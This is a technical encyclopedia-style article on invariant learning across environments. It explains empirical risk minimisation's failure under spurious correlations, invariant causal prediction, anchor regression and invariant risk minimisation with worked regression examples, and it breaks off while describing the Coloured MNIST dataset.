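# Invariant risk minimisation and invariant predictors across environments

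## What an invariant predictor is, and why pooled training misses it

Invariant learning is a family of machine-learning methods for prediction problems whose data come from several settings, such as different hospitals, countries or experimental conditions. These methods keep only the relations between inputs and target that hold in every setting, in the hope that they will also hold in a setting that contributed no data. Statisticians began using the idea in the 2010s to find causes. Its best-known form in machine learning, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), introduced in 2019, adds a penalty to ordinary training.

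The usual illustration is a cow on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed that recognition algorithms that found cows on Alpine pastures missed them or classified them poorly on a beach or in a boat. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a thought experiment in which someone trains a neural network to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in the photographs stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so the network can reach a low training error by sorting green pictures from beige ones, but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on sand.

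A record of where each photograph was taken can reveal that grass is an unreliable cue for cows. In one country 80% of the cows might stand on grass, and in another 90%. The link between grass and cows is strong in both countries but varies between them, whereas cows have the same shape in both.

### The terms

An *environment*, which many papers call a domain, is a setting with its own joint distribution of the inputs X and the target Y. It can be a hospital with its own protocol, a season, or a laboratory condition. The training environments are the few that supplied data. The set of all environments is much larger and includes every setting where the predictor might have to work, even hypothetical ones.

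The *risk* of a predictor f in environment e, written R_e(f), is its expected error on data from that environment. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), the ordinary training method, pools the data from all training environments and chooses the predictor with the smallest average error. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation* means accuracy in environments not used in training. Arjovsky and his co-authors measure it by the *worst-case risk*, the largest R_e(f) over all environments.

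Arjovsky (2019) admits in his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, that this choice of measure is open to dispute. One very noisy environment can dominate the maximum and hide the difference between two predictors everywhere else. An average over likely environments would be the natural alternative, but we can't specify how likely each one is. He also grants that, given enough training environments, no method beats ERM if future environments come from the same source as the training ones, the average error is what matters, and nothing is known about how the environments are related. Invariant learning is meant for problems with few training environments, new ones that may lie far outside their range, and some structure that all of them share.

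An *invariant feature* is a feature whose relation to the target Y is the same in every environment considered, like the animal's shape. A *spurious feature* is one whose relation to Y changes, like the background. An *invariant predictor* uses features for which the best final prediction rule is the same in every environment. For squared error, this means that the mean of Y among cases with the same feature values must not depend on the environment. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) uses a stricter condition, requiring the whole distribution of Y given the features, including its spread, to stay the same.

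Research on invariant prediction uses causal theory to explain how environments arise. A *structural causal model* is a set of equations, each of which gives one variable as a function of its direct causes, called its *causal parents*, and independent noise. An *intervention* changes one or more of these equations, which produces a new environment.

A *discriminative model* describes the target given the input, p(y|x), such as the probability that a given picture shows a cow. A *generative model* describes how the inputs arise, either for a given target, p(x|y), or jointly with it, p(x,y). For example, it could describe what pictures of cows look like. ERM and IRM, as used here, both train discriminative models.

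### One cause, one effect

A small regression problem from Arjovsky and colleagues shows the trouble exactly. It has two inputs and three equations:

- X1 = noise with variance s
- Y = X1 + noise with variance s
- X2 = Y + noise with variance 1

All the noise terms are Gaussian, independent and centred on zero. X1 is the only causal parent of Y, and X2 is an effect of Y. The number s is 10 in the first training environment and 20 in the second. The set of all environments covers every change to the equations for X1 and X2, and every change to the noise in Y up to some fixed maximum.

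Regressing Y on X1 alone by least squares gives a coefficient of 1 for every s. Regressing Y on X2 alone gives s/(s + ½), which is 0.952 in the first environment and 0.976 in the second. With both inputs, the best rule weights each in inverse proportion to the variance of the noise separating it from Y. That variance is s for X1 and 1 for X2, so the weights are in the ratio 1/s to 1, which makes them 1/(s+1) on X1 and s/(s+1) on X2. These are 1/11 and 10/11 in the first environment, and 1/21 and 20/21 in the second.

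Only the regression on X1 gives a useful rule that is the same in both environments. (Always predicting zero is also invariant, since Y averages zero in each, but it explains none of the variation in Y.) The example also shows how the two definitions of invariance given above differ. The mean of Y given X1 is X1 in both environments, but the spread around it doubles from one to the other, so X1 meets the definition based on averages but not the stricter one.

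What does ERM do with the pooled data? Take any rule that predicts aX1 + bX2. Substituting the equations gives its squared error in an environment:

R_s(a, b) = s(1 − a − b)² + s(1 − b)² + b²

The variance s enters this expression only as a multiplier, so with equal amounts of data from both environments, the average error is the same as the error in a single environment with s = 15. The pooled fit is therefore the fit for s = 15, which puts a weight of 1/16 on X1 and 15/16 on X2, the effect.

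It is right to do so by every check the training data allow. The table compares its squared error with those of the invariant rule, which predicts Y using X1 alone, and of always predicting zero.

| Environment | Pooled rule | Invariant rule | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 10 | 0.92 | 10 | 20 |
| s = 20 | 0.96 | 20 | 40 |
| Average of the two | 0.94 | 15 | 30 |
| s = 15, X2 replaced by independent noise of variance 1 | 29.06 | 15 | 30 |

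The invariant rule's average error over the training environments is sixteen times that of the pooled rule. Validation on held-out data would still favour the pooled rule, because that data comes from the same two environments.

In the last row, an intervention cuts the link from Y to X2, so X2 becomes noise unrelated to the target. The pooled rule still puts 15/16 of its weight on X2, and its error rises from 0.94 to about 29, barely better than always predicting zero. The invariant rule doesn't use X2, so its error stays at 15. If an intervention instead fixes X2 at one million, a value that Arjovsky and his co-authors use, the pooled rule's squared error is close to 900 billion. Since X2 can take any value, every linear rule with some weight on X2 has an infinite worst-case risk. So does every linear rule whose weight on X1 differs from 1, because an intervention can make X1 arbitrarily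 large. Predicting Y by X1 is therefore the only linear rule with a finite worst-case risk, although it gives up a great deal of accuracy wherever X2 stays reliable.

The cow classifier fails for a different reason than the regression, though people often conflate the two. Arjovsky points out that the animal's shape predicts the label perfectly, while the background predicts it only about nine times in ten. With unlimited data that included enough cows on beaches, ERM would learn to use shape. It fails because the data are limited and the networks have more parameters than there are training examples. Lopez-Paz (2026) hypothesises in *Against All Likelihood* that the network quickly learns the background rule, which covers most of the pictures, and then memorises the labels of the few that break it, so training error reaches zero without the network using shape. More varied photographs could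 solve that problem, but in the regression, more data from the same two environments would only make the estimates of the weights, 1/16 and 15/16, more precise.

### What shuffling destroys

Most learning algorithms assume that training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution. People who prepare datasets often make this true by shuffling, but Bottou (2020) objects on a slide in *Learning Representations using Causal Invariance* that "Nature does not shuffle the data." For example, NIST's handwritten digits came from different writers working under different conditions. The makers of MNIST, the standard benchmark drawn from that collection, shuffled the digits so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers.

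Fitting the regression on both inputs separately in each environment gives X2 a weight of 10/11 in one and 20/21 in the other. That difference is the evidence against X2. Pooling the data removes this evidence because it gives only one weight, 15/16. Randomly splitting the shuffled data in half does not recover it, because both halves follow the same distribution.

Could a cleverer analysis of the pooled data still find the invariant feature? Not without further assumptions, as Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show with a case small enough to check by hand. X1, X2 and Y are each 0 or 1, and there are two environments of equal size. Now consider two ways in which the data might have arisen:

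- X1 causes Y, and Y equals X1 in 75% of cases in both environments. X2 is a noisy copy of Y that matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- X2 causes Y, and Y equals X2 in 85% of cases in both environments. X1 is a noisy copy of Y that matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

The two processes give the same table when the environments are pooled. Both inputs match Y in 63.75% of cases, only X1 does in 11.25%, only X2 does in 21.25%, and neither does in 3.75%. The invariant feature is X1 under the first process and X2 under the second. A learner that sees only the pooled table has to return the same answer for both processes, so it relies on the changing feature in at least one of them. With the environment labels, it can easily identify the changing feature, because that feature's match rate differs between environments.

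Lin and colleagues then prove a general version, in which a second process with different invariant features can always reproduce the pooled distribution. Identifying the invariant features therefore requires something beyond the pooled inputs and targets. This could be an outside assumption, for instance that a network will learn the spurious feature first, or side information such as the time or place of each observation, which may stand in for the missing environment labels.

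### Why reweighting does not bring it back

ERM may have failed only because it mixed the two environments in the wrong proportions. If so, a natural fix is to keep the environment labels and use them to reweight the environments.

In the regression, reweighting the environments cannot bring the weight on X2 near zero. The error formula shows that, for any non-negative environment weights that sum to one, the weighted error equals the error at a single value of s, the weighted mean of 10 and 20. That mean lies between 10 and 20, so the weight on X2 lies between 10/11 and 20/21.

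Robust optimisation minimises the largest error over the training environments instead of the average, but its solution falls in the same range. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, this solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training errors, with non-negative weights. In this example, the plain version puts all the weight on the noisier environment, s = 20, and gives X2 a coefficient of 20/21. A common refinement first subtracts the variance of Y in each environment, so that noisy environments do not dominate. This moves the coefficient to 10/11, the other end of the range.

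Bottou describes the limit geometrically. Mixtures with positive weights fill the region between the training environments, and a robust method's error guarantee holds only inside that region. His example is a log of search-engine queries collected over several days. Some queries, such as "back to school", become less popular each day, while others become more popular. If the trend continues, the rising queries will make up a larger share of next week's traffic than of any logged day's, so no mixture of the logged days can match that share.

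Reaching such a point takes a negative weight. In the regression, doubling the first environment's error and subtracting the second's cancels every term in s and leaves b², which is smallest when X2 gets no weight. But b² does not depend on the weight on X1, and a low value of such a difference does not bound the error in any real environment. Requiring one rule to be optimal in each training environment separately is a stronger demand. Among rules that use X1 alone, the coefficient 1 minimises the error at both s = 10 and s = 20, so it is a stationary point of every weighted sum of the two errors, even if some weights are negative.

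## Invariant causal prediction, 2012 to 2018

The rule that predicts Y from its cause held under every intervention in the regression above because none of them changed how Y depends on X1. When an intervention replaces one equation of a structural causal model, the other equations stay the same. Researchers call this property *autonomy* or *modularity*, and the idea goes back at least to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1944.

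Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues worked out what this means for machine learning in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012). One of their examples is splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin the copies they make of their genes. Two species have different genomes, but the splicing mechanism is probably much the same in both, so a model trained on one species to predict splicing from the genetic sequence could also work on the other. More generally, they assume that the mechanism, p(effect|cause), contains no information about the distribution of the cause, and that a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other.

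If the input X causes the target Y, then p(y|x) stays the same when the inputs shift, though a fitted model may still need adjusting because it may fit poorly where the old inputs were rare. Many common tasks instead predict a cause from its effect, which Schölkopf and colleagues call *anticausal* prediction. In digit classification, for example, the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image. Here p(x|y) is the stable part, and p(y|x) changes with the frequency of each digit. Suppose a particular scrawl is twice as likely when the writer means a 7 as when the writer means a 1. If the two digits are equally common, the scrawl is a 7 with probability 2/3. If 1s become four times as common as 7s, that probability falls to 1/3, although p(x|y) is unchanged. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore recommend modelling p(x|y) first and then applying Bayes' rule, p(y|x) = p(x|y)p(y)/p(x).

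Schölkopf and colleagues checked the distinction indirectly, using published results on semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled inputs to the labelled training data. Unlabelled inputs improve only the estimate of p(x), so they should be useless when X causes Y but may help when Y causes X. In one collection of regression datasets, adding unlabelled inputs reduced the error on all seven datasets judged anticausal or confounded (p = 0.016), but made no significant difference on the nine judged causal (p = 0.65). This fits the hypothesis, but the samples are small, and the researchers relied on their own judgement to classify the datasets.

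### The procedure

Schölkopf and colleagues took the direction of causation as known. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, reversed the reasoning. If the relation between Y and its causal parents is the same in every environment, we can look for the parents by looking for relations that do not change. Their procedure, invariant causal prediction (ICP), has four steps:

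1. List every subset of the inputs, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, test whether a single linear regression of Y on those inputs, with the same coefficients and the same noise distribution, fits all environments.
3. Discard the subsets that the test rejects at a chosen level α, such as 5%.
4. Output the inputs that appear in every remaining subset. If no subset remains, output nothing.

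Peters and colleagues give two versions of the test. For each environment, the first version fits the regression on all the others and checks whether its prediction errors in the held-out environment are larger than chance would explain. The second, which is faster but approximate, fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals in each environment with those in the rest.

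A variant of the earlier regression shows how the steps work. Let the noise in Y have variance 10 in both environments, and let the variance of X1 be 10 in the first and 20 in the second. As before, X2 is Y plus noise of variance 1. With unlimited data, the four subsets give these results:

| Inputs used | Coefficients, first environment | Coefficients, second environment | Residual variances | Accepted? |
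|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20 and 30 | No |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 10 and 10 | Yes |
| X2 | 0.952 | 0.968 | 0.952 and 0.968 | No |
| X1 and X2 | 1/11 and 10/11 | 1/11 and 10/11 | 0.909 and 0.909 | Yes |

Two subsets pass, and X1 is the only input in both, so ICP outputs X1. The larger subset passes because neither environment changed the equation for X2. The larger subset also predicts Y with a squared error of 0.91, compared with 10 for X1 alone. Invariance across the training environments is therefore not enough to identify the causes, so ICP takes the intersection of the passing subsets.

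In the original regression, the noise in Y doubled between environments, so ICP would reject all four subsets, including X1 alone, and output nothing. Arjovsky and colleagues included such cases when they compared IRM with ICP on synthetic data.

### The guarantee and its conditions

With probability at least 1 − α, every variable in ICP's output is a causal parent of Y. The set of true parents satisfies the hypothesis under test, so a valid test rejects this set with probability at most α. When the test accepts it, ICP's output contains only true parents, because the output is the intersection of all accepted subsets.

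ICP may run thousands of tests, but its guarantee needs no correction for multiple testing because it depends only on the test of the true set of causal parents. Wrongly accepting another subset can remove variables from the output but never add any.

The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- No environment changes the equation for Y or the distribution of its noise. Environments may change any other equation, and the analyst doesn't need to know which. (IRM later allowed a wider set of interventions, including some changes to the noise in Y.)
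- The noise in Y is independent of its parents. A hidden common cause of Y and one of its parents would violate this.
- The data include the direct causes of Y. A missing cause does no harm if it is unrelated to the observed parents and no environment changes it, since it then acts as part of the noise.
- In the original version, Y is a linear function of its parents.

When an assumption fails, often no subset passes the test and ICP outputs nothing, which is uninformative but not false. Hidden variables can also lead it to output an indirect cause in place of a direct one. Peters and colleagues prove that the output still contains only direct or indirect causes of Y if the tests make no errors and do not assume linearity, and if no effects in the system cancel exactly.

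### Yeast genes

Peters and colleagues tried ICP on measurements of the activity of 6,170 yeast genes. One environment was 160 samples of ordinary yeast, and the other was 1,479 strains that each had one gene deleted. They split the deletion strains into thirds and predicted the effects of the deletions in each third without using its data, which they then used to check the predictions. A predicted effect of one gene on another counted as correct if deleting the first gene pushed the activity of the second into the top or bottom 1% of its usual range.

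ICP found eight cause-and-effect pairs that the deletion data could check, and six were correct. Random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time. Each competing method got at most two of its eight top-ranked pairs right. The result depends somewhat on the settings. With a looser requirement for how well the model must fit, ICP found 21 pairs, of which nine were correct.

Eight pairs is a small number out of about nine million possible pairs. If 9.2% of those count as real effects, there were more than 800,000 to find. Many of these are indirect effects, which ICP is not designed to detect, but the gap still shows how cautious the method is. ICP was also cautious in simulations. Across 100 scenarios, it kept its rate of false selections within the intended 5%, whereas every other method reached at least 40% in some scenario. It was best at recovering the exact set of parents in only 23 scenarios,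 while LiNGAM, which exploits non-Gaussian noise, was best in 54.

### Empty outputs, too many subsets, and pixels

Small samples can easily leave ICP with an empty output. In the table above, the coefficients on X2 alone differ by 0.015 between environments. With 200 observations from each environment, the standard error of that difference is about 0.02, so the test will usually accept X2 alone. X1 alone also passes, and since the two subsets have no variable in common, the output is empty.

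More data won't help if the environments are too similar. With a single environment, the output is always empty in theory, because the empty subset passes. Peters and colleagues prove that, in a linear Gaussian model, ICP recovers all the parents from unlimited data if each input in turn is the sole target of an intervention that shifts its mean or changes its noise variance. This condition isn't necessary, and sometimes one well-placed intervention is enough. But analysts who don't design their own environments seldom know whether either condition holds.

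The search also quickly becomes slow as inputs are added, because p inputs have 2^p subsets. Peters and colleagues analysed 13 attributes of 4,739 American school pupils to find out what leads to a college degree. They split the pupils into two environments by distance from the nearest four-year college. The 13 attributes gave 8,192 subsets, of which 1,565 passed the invariance test. Only the pupil's test score and whether the father had a college degree had effects whose 90% confidence intervals excluded zero.

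Thirteen attributes are manageable, but even a 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 inputs and about 10^236 subsets. An analyst can cap the size of the subsets or first select a few promising inputs. Peters and colleagues did both with the yeast genes, keeping ten candidates per target and testing subsets of up to three. The guarantee then also requires that the selection keep the true parents. Later hardness results address whether any algorithm can avoid this much computation in general.

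Even with unlimited computing power, ICP would be of little use for images. A pixel at a fixed position can show a cow's ear in one photograph and grass in the next, whereas a column in a medical table might hold blood pressure for every patient. The invariant feature, the animal's shape, is a function of many pixels, and ICP cannot construct such functions. The handwritten digits pose a further problem because the label causes the image. None of the label's parents are pixels, so the correct output of ICP is the empty set.

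### Nonlinear relations

The assumption of linearity can be relaxed, though with a trade-off. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017) replace the comparison of regression coefficients with the more general condition that Y must be independent of the environment given the inputs in the subset. The rest of the procedure is the same.

One of their examples shows why this matters. Let the environment shift X1, and define

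- Y = X1 + ½X1² + noise
- X2 = ½X1² − X1 + Y + noise

with Gaussian noise of equal variance. Substituting the first equation into the second gives X2 = X1² plus both noise terms. The linear rule X1 + ½X2 then predicts Y with an error of half the difference between the two noise terms, and the distribution of that error is the same in every environment. With unlimited data, linear ICP accepts this subset and no other, so it declares X2 a cause of Y when it is an effect. The example needs finely tuned equations, but it shows that a wrong model can produce a false answer as well as an empty one.

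This general condition gives a weaker guarantee, because no test of it can be both valid and useful without further assumptions. Heinze-Deml and colleagues therefore compared six tests in simulations. The most reliable test fits a nonlinear model to the pooled data and then compares the distribution of its residuals across environments. All six tests kept false selections near or below 5%, but they often missed real parents, especially when the target had three.

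Heinze-Deml and colleagues then applied the method to national fertility rates, with nine candidate causes and the continents as environments. Three subsets passed. One contained only mortality under the age of five, and the other two contained infant mortality and economic and social indicators. No variable was in all three, so the output was empty.

That answer discards useful information, because every accepted subset included one of the two mortality rates. Heinze-Deml and colleagues therefore also report *defining sets*, which are minimal sets of variables that share at least one member with every accepted subset. The two mortality rates form such a set. With the chosen confidence, at least one of them is a direct cause of fertility, but we can't tell which from the data. This conclusion assumes that the data include all the important causes, which Heinze-Deml and colleagues concede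 is debatable.

They also left out each continent in turn and predicted how fertility in its countries changed between 1973 and 2008. Intervals designed to contain the true change at least 80% of the time did so in 88% of cases. When a random forest, a standard prediction method, used all nine variables, its intervals contained the true change in only 61% of cases.

### From finding causes to predicting

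Someone who only wants good predictions in a new environment may not care which variables are causes. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) assume only that some subset of the inputs has the same relation to Y in every environment. The subset may include effects of Y as well as causes. Once they know the subset, they pool the data and regress Y on those inputs alone.

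They prove that this rule has the smallest possible worst-case error over all environments that share the invariant relation. In the linear case, this holds because the rule's squared error equals the variance of the noise in Y, whatever happens to the other inputs, and no rule can do better in an environment where those inputs carry no further information about Y.

The theorem assumes that the relation also holds in the new environment, which no test on the training data can confirm. In the four-subset table, X1 alone and the pair X1 and X2 are both invariant in training. If X2 might be disturbed later, X1 alone is the safe choice. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues state that such an assumption is unavoidable.

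They also compare average errors, which is a harder test for an invariant rule. In their example, one extra input is an effect of Y, and the strength of that effect varies at random between environments. If its average strength is zero, the invariant rule has a lower average error than pooling over new environments. If the average is not zero, the invariant rule has the lower error only when the strength varies enough. With less variation, the extra input predicts Y reliably, so pooling does better by using it.

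### Anchor regression

Subset methods either use an input or drop it. *Anchor regression* (2018) introduced a compromise with an adjustable setting. An *anchor* is a variable A that influences the system without being influenced by it, such as the environment label. For a linear rule with coefficients b and variables centred on zero, let r = Y − Xb be the residual, and let r_A be the part of it that a linear regression on A predicts. Anchor regression chooses b to minimise

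E[(r − r_A)²] + γ E[r_A²]

If the anchors are environment labels, r_A is the average residual in each environment. The first term then measures errors within environments, and the second measures differences between the environments' average residuals. At γ = 1 the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is the pooled fit. A larger γ makes the fit to the training data worse but gives average residuals that differ less between environments.

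A small example shows the trade. Let X1 have variance 1, let Y be X1 plus noise of variance 1, and let X2 be Y plus noise of variance 1. One training environment also adds 1 to X2, and the other subtracts 1. The best rule then puts a weight of 1/(2 + γ) on X2 and the remainder on X1. Its squared error depends on how far a new environment shifts X2:

| Rule | Shift of 1, as in training | Shift of 3 | Shift of 10 |
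|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (pooled), weight 1/3 on X2 | 0.67 | 1.56 | 11.67 |
| γ = 9, weight 1/11 on X2 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.66 |
| No weight on X2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Anchor regression minimises the worst-case error over shifts in the directions the anchors produced in training, up to √γ times as strong. With γ = 9, the rule is therefore the best possible for a shift three times as large as in training. If the shifts will be moderate, ignoring X2 altogether discards information that would help prediction.

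The anchor regression model in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) also allows hidden variables that affect both X and Y, and anchors that affect Y directly, both of which ICP forbids. If the anchors affect Y only through X, the model is the instrumental-variable model of econometrics. The paper also extends the method to nonlinear prediction, so analysts can use random forests or neural networks.

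With environment labels as anchors, however, the penalty depends only on differences in averages between environments. In the opening regression example, every variable averages zero in both environments, and only the variances change. The penalty is therefore zero for every linear rule, so anchor regression returns the pooled rule no matter how large γ is.

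## Invariant risk minimisation, 2019

Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the search over subsets with a search over *representations* to handle inputs such as pixels, where subset methods fail. A representation Φ is a function, possibly a neural network, that turns the input into features. A second function w, which they call the classifier even in regression problems, turns the features into a prediction, w(Φ(x)). IRM searches for a representation for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment.

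### The two-level problem

Written as an optimisation problem, with w∘Φ meaning "apply Φ, then w", IRM is:

- minimise, over Φ and w, the sum of R_e(w∘Φ) over the training environments e
- subject to the condition that, in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a smaller error than w

Without the condition, this would be ERM. The condition rules out representations whose best classifier changes between environments, and minimising the sum selects the most accurate predictor among those that remain. In the opening regression, both "predict X1" and "always predict zero" meet the condition, and IRM selects the first because its average error is 15 rather than 30.

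The problem has two levels because each condition contains a minimisation. To check a single Φ, we would have to find the best classifier in every environment, and repeat this after each small change to Φ.

For squared error, the condition comes down to equal conditional means, as in the definition of an invariant predictor, because the mean of Y is the single prediction with the smallest squared error. The same holds for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification. With labels 0 and 1, suppose a share p of the cases in environment e with feature value h has label 1, and the classifier gives label 1 a probability of q. The average loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = p, and p is the mean of Y among these cases. For both losses, the best classifier in each environment is therefore the conditional mean E_e[Y | Φ(X) = h], and one classifier can be the best in environments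 e and e′ exactly when

E_e[Y | Φ(X) = h] = E_e′[Y | Φ(X) = h]

for every h that occurs in both. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, give a full proof. If a value h occurs in only one environment, w can simply follow that environment, so the condition places no restriction there.

This condition concerns the target given the features, so the features themselves may be distributed differently in each environment. Many methods of *domain adaptation*, an older approach to the same problem, instead look for features with the same distribution in every environment, which can lead to large errors. Suppose half the patients in one hospital have a disease and 90% in another. A classifier built on features with the same distribution in both hospitals must diagnose the disease equally often in both. If it diagnoses the disease in half the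 patients, it is right in at most 60% of cases in the second hospital.

### From the condition to a gradient penalty

Gradient descent needs a smooth quantity to minimise. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore moved the condition into the objective as a penalty:

Σ_e [ R_e(w∘Φ) + λ D(w, Φ, e) ]

Here D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Choosing D is the difficult part.

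They worked it out for linear classifiers and squared error, where the best coefficients in environment e solve the *normal equations* of least squares:

E_e[Φ(X)Φ(X)ᵀ] w = E_e[Φ(X)Y]

The squared distance between w and the solution w_e fails as a choice for D, although it is the obvious one. Consider the opening regression with s = 10, the representation (X1, cX2), where c scales X2, and w = (1, 0), which predicts Y by X1. For any nonzero c, the best coefficients are 1/11 on the first feature and 10/(11c) on the second, because least squares compensates for a small c with a large coefficient. The squared distance is then about 0.83 × (1 + 1/c²), which is 1.65 at c = 1 and about 8,265 at c = 0.01. At c = 0 the second feature vanishes, w becomes optimal and the distance drops to zero. The penalty is therefore discontinuous at c = 0, the representation we want, and minimising it from any other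 value pushes c away from zero.

The explosion comes from solving the normal equations, which involves inverting a matrix. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid the inversion by measuring how badly w violates the equations:

D_lin = ‖E_e[Φ(X)Φ(X)ᵀ] w − E_e[Φ(X)Y]‖²

In the example, this equals 100c², a smooth curve with its minimum at c = 0. In general, D_lin is zero exactly when w is optimal in environment e.

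However, training could make D_lin arbitrarily small without making the predictor any more invariant. For example, multiplying the features by 0.01 and the classifier by 100 divides D_lin by 10,000 but leaves every prediction unchanged. Holding w fixed and training only Φ prevents this. Since Φ can absorb any rescaling or other invertible change of the features, w can be fixed at any non-zero value, including (1, 0, …, 0). With that choice, only one feature affects the prediction, so Φ needs only one output and w can be the number 1.0.

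Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear predictors, fixing the classifier at 1.0 loses no generality. A coefficient vector v can be split into a linear representation and a linear classifier that is optimal in every environment if and only if v·∇R_e(v) = 0 in each of them. That product is the rate at which the error changes when we scale all the predictions up slightly, so the condition means that rescaling the predictions would not reduce the error in any environment.

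The last step extends the penalty to other losses. With a single output and w = 1, the violation of the normal equations is E_e[Φ(X)²] − E_e[Φ(X)Y], which is half the derivative of the squared error of w·Φ(X) with respect to w. Cross-entropy has such a derivative too. Using its square as the penalty gives IRMv1, the practical version of IRM:

minimise over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_{w|w=1.0} R_e(w·Φ)‖² ]

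The subscript means we take the gradient with respect to w at w = 1.0. If Φ has several outputs, as in multi-class classification, the same w multiplies all of them.

The pooled rule from the opening regression, with weights of 1/16 on X1 and 15/16 on X2, illustrates the penalty. The derivative of its error with respect to w is +0.59 in the first environment and −0.59 in the second, so slightly smaller predictions would be better in the first and slightly larger ones in the second. The two derivatives add up to zero, so changing w slightly would not reduce the pooled error that ERM minimises. IRMv1 squares each derivative before adding, so they can't cancel. For the rule that predicts Y by X1, both derivatives are zero.

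Rescaling is only one way to change a classifier, so a zero penalty does not guarantee that the conditional means agree. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether a predictor that is not invariant could have zero penalty, and others settled the question by 2021.

### What λ does

At λ = 0, IRMv1 is ERM. As λ grows, the method becomes less accurate in the training environments but brings the derivatives closer to zero. The table shows the linear rule that minimises the IRMv1 objective in the opening regression, given unlimited data. The last column gives the error in the environment with s = 15 where X2 is unrelated noise.

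| λ | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Average training error | Error when X2 is noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 29.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 9.19 | 15.16 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 13.43 | 15.00 |
| Limit as λ grows | 1 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The weight on X2 shrinks slowly as λ grows. When this weight is a small number b, it lowers the training error roughly in proportion to b but adds a penalty proportional only to b⁴. Every finite λ therefore leaves some weight on X2, which makes the worst-case risk infinite. But λ = 1,000 already gives nearly all the protection against the single intervention in the last column.

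This gradual behaviour is an advantage over ICP's all-or-nothing tests because IRMv1 should still return an approximately invariant rule when the data satisfy an invariance only approximately. Arjovsky also suggests accepting less invariance when a model is too simple to capture the true relation, since strict invariance might then reduce accuracy too much.

The starting point of training also matters, because the objective is not convex. In the regression, the penalty is zero for only two linear rules, "predict X1" and "always predict zero". With λ = 100,000, gradient descent that starts near zero can get stuck there, because moving towards "predict X1" would at first raise the penalty by more than it lowers the error. Starting from the pooled rule avoids this, because the penalty keeps falling along a path from that rule to "predict X1".

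### The algorithm

Neural networks usually train on small random batches of data. The gradient from a batch is the true gradient plus sampling noise, so squaring it adds the variance of that noise to the penalty on average. For example, in the environment with s = 20, the rule that predicts Y by X1 has a true gradient of zero, but its gradient from a batch of 100 cases has a variance of 16. With λ = 1,000, this would add an average penalty of 16,000, even though the rule is invariant.

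Arjovsky and colleagues therefore draw two separate batches from the environment and multiply their gradients. The two noise terms are independent and average out, so the expected product is the square of the true gradient. A single product can be negative, but it is right on average. In pseudocode:

```
w = 1.0                                # stays fixed
repeat:
    total = 0
    for each training environment e:
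        draw two separate batches A and B from e
        gA = gradient in w of the mean loss of w·Φ(x) on A
        gB = gradient in w of the mean loss of w·Φ(x) on B
        total = total + mean loss on A and B + λ · (gA · gB)
    change the parameters of Φ by one gradient step to reduce total
```

The final step differentiates through gA and gB, which standard software does automatically. The sample code in the 2019 paper gets A and B by splitting a single shuffled batch into its odd- and even-numbered examples. It multiplies the error by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty unscaled, which is equivalent to setting λ = 100,000.

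### A test on synthetic data

Arjovsky and colleagues first tried IRMv1 on an enlarged version of the opening regression, with ten causes of the target in place of X1 and ten effects in place of X2. Three yes-or-no choices gave eight variants:

- The learner saw either the causes and effects themselves or a scrambled version, in which an orthogonal matrix mixed all twenty.
- A ten-dimensional hidden variable either did or did not influence the causes, the target and the effects.
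- The noise that changed between environments was either the noise in the target or the noise in the effects.

In environment e, the changing noise had variance e². For each experiment, the researchers drew 1,000 samples from training environments with e = 0.2, 2 and 5. They used the environment with e = 5 to choose λ for IRMv1, which they compared with ERM and ICP. After undoing any scrambling, they measured how far each method's weights on the causes were from the true weights, and how much weight it put on the effects, whose true weights are zero.

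IRMv1 estimated the weights on both causes and effects most accurately in all eight variants, usually with errors orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. ICP gave the effects small weights, but it also rejected most of the causes, so its errors on the causes' weights were large.

The comparison put ICP at a disadvantage because its assumptions hold in only one of the eight variants, the one with no scrambling, no hidden variable and constant noise in the target. Scrambling alone violates them, because each observed input is then a mixture of causes and effects, and no subset contains only causes. The result shows that IRMv1 can handle problems outside ICP's scope, but it is weaker evidence of which method is better within that scope. The data also suited IRMv1, since every relation in them was linear.

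### Coloured MNIST

The second experiment used images and a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues built a dataset called Coloured MNIST from the handwritten digits of MNIST in four steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 25% to get the final label, which is the target.
3. Copy the final label to a colour code, and flip the code with a probability that depends on the environment: 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.
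4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

| Environment | Digit matches label | Colour matches label |
|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 75% | 80% |
| Second training environment | 75% | 90% |
| Test environment | 75% | 10% |

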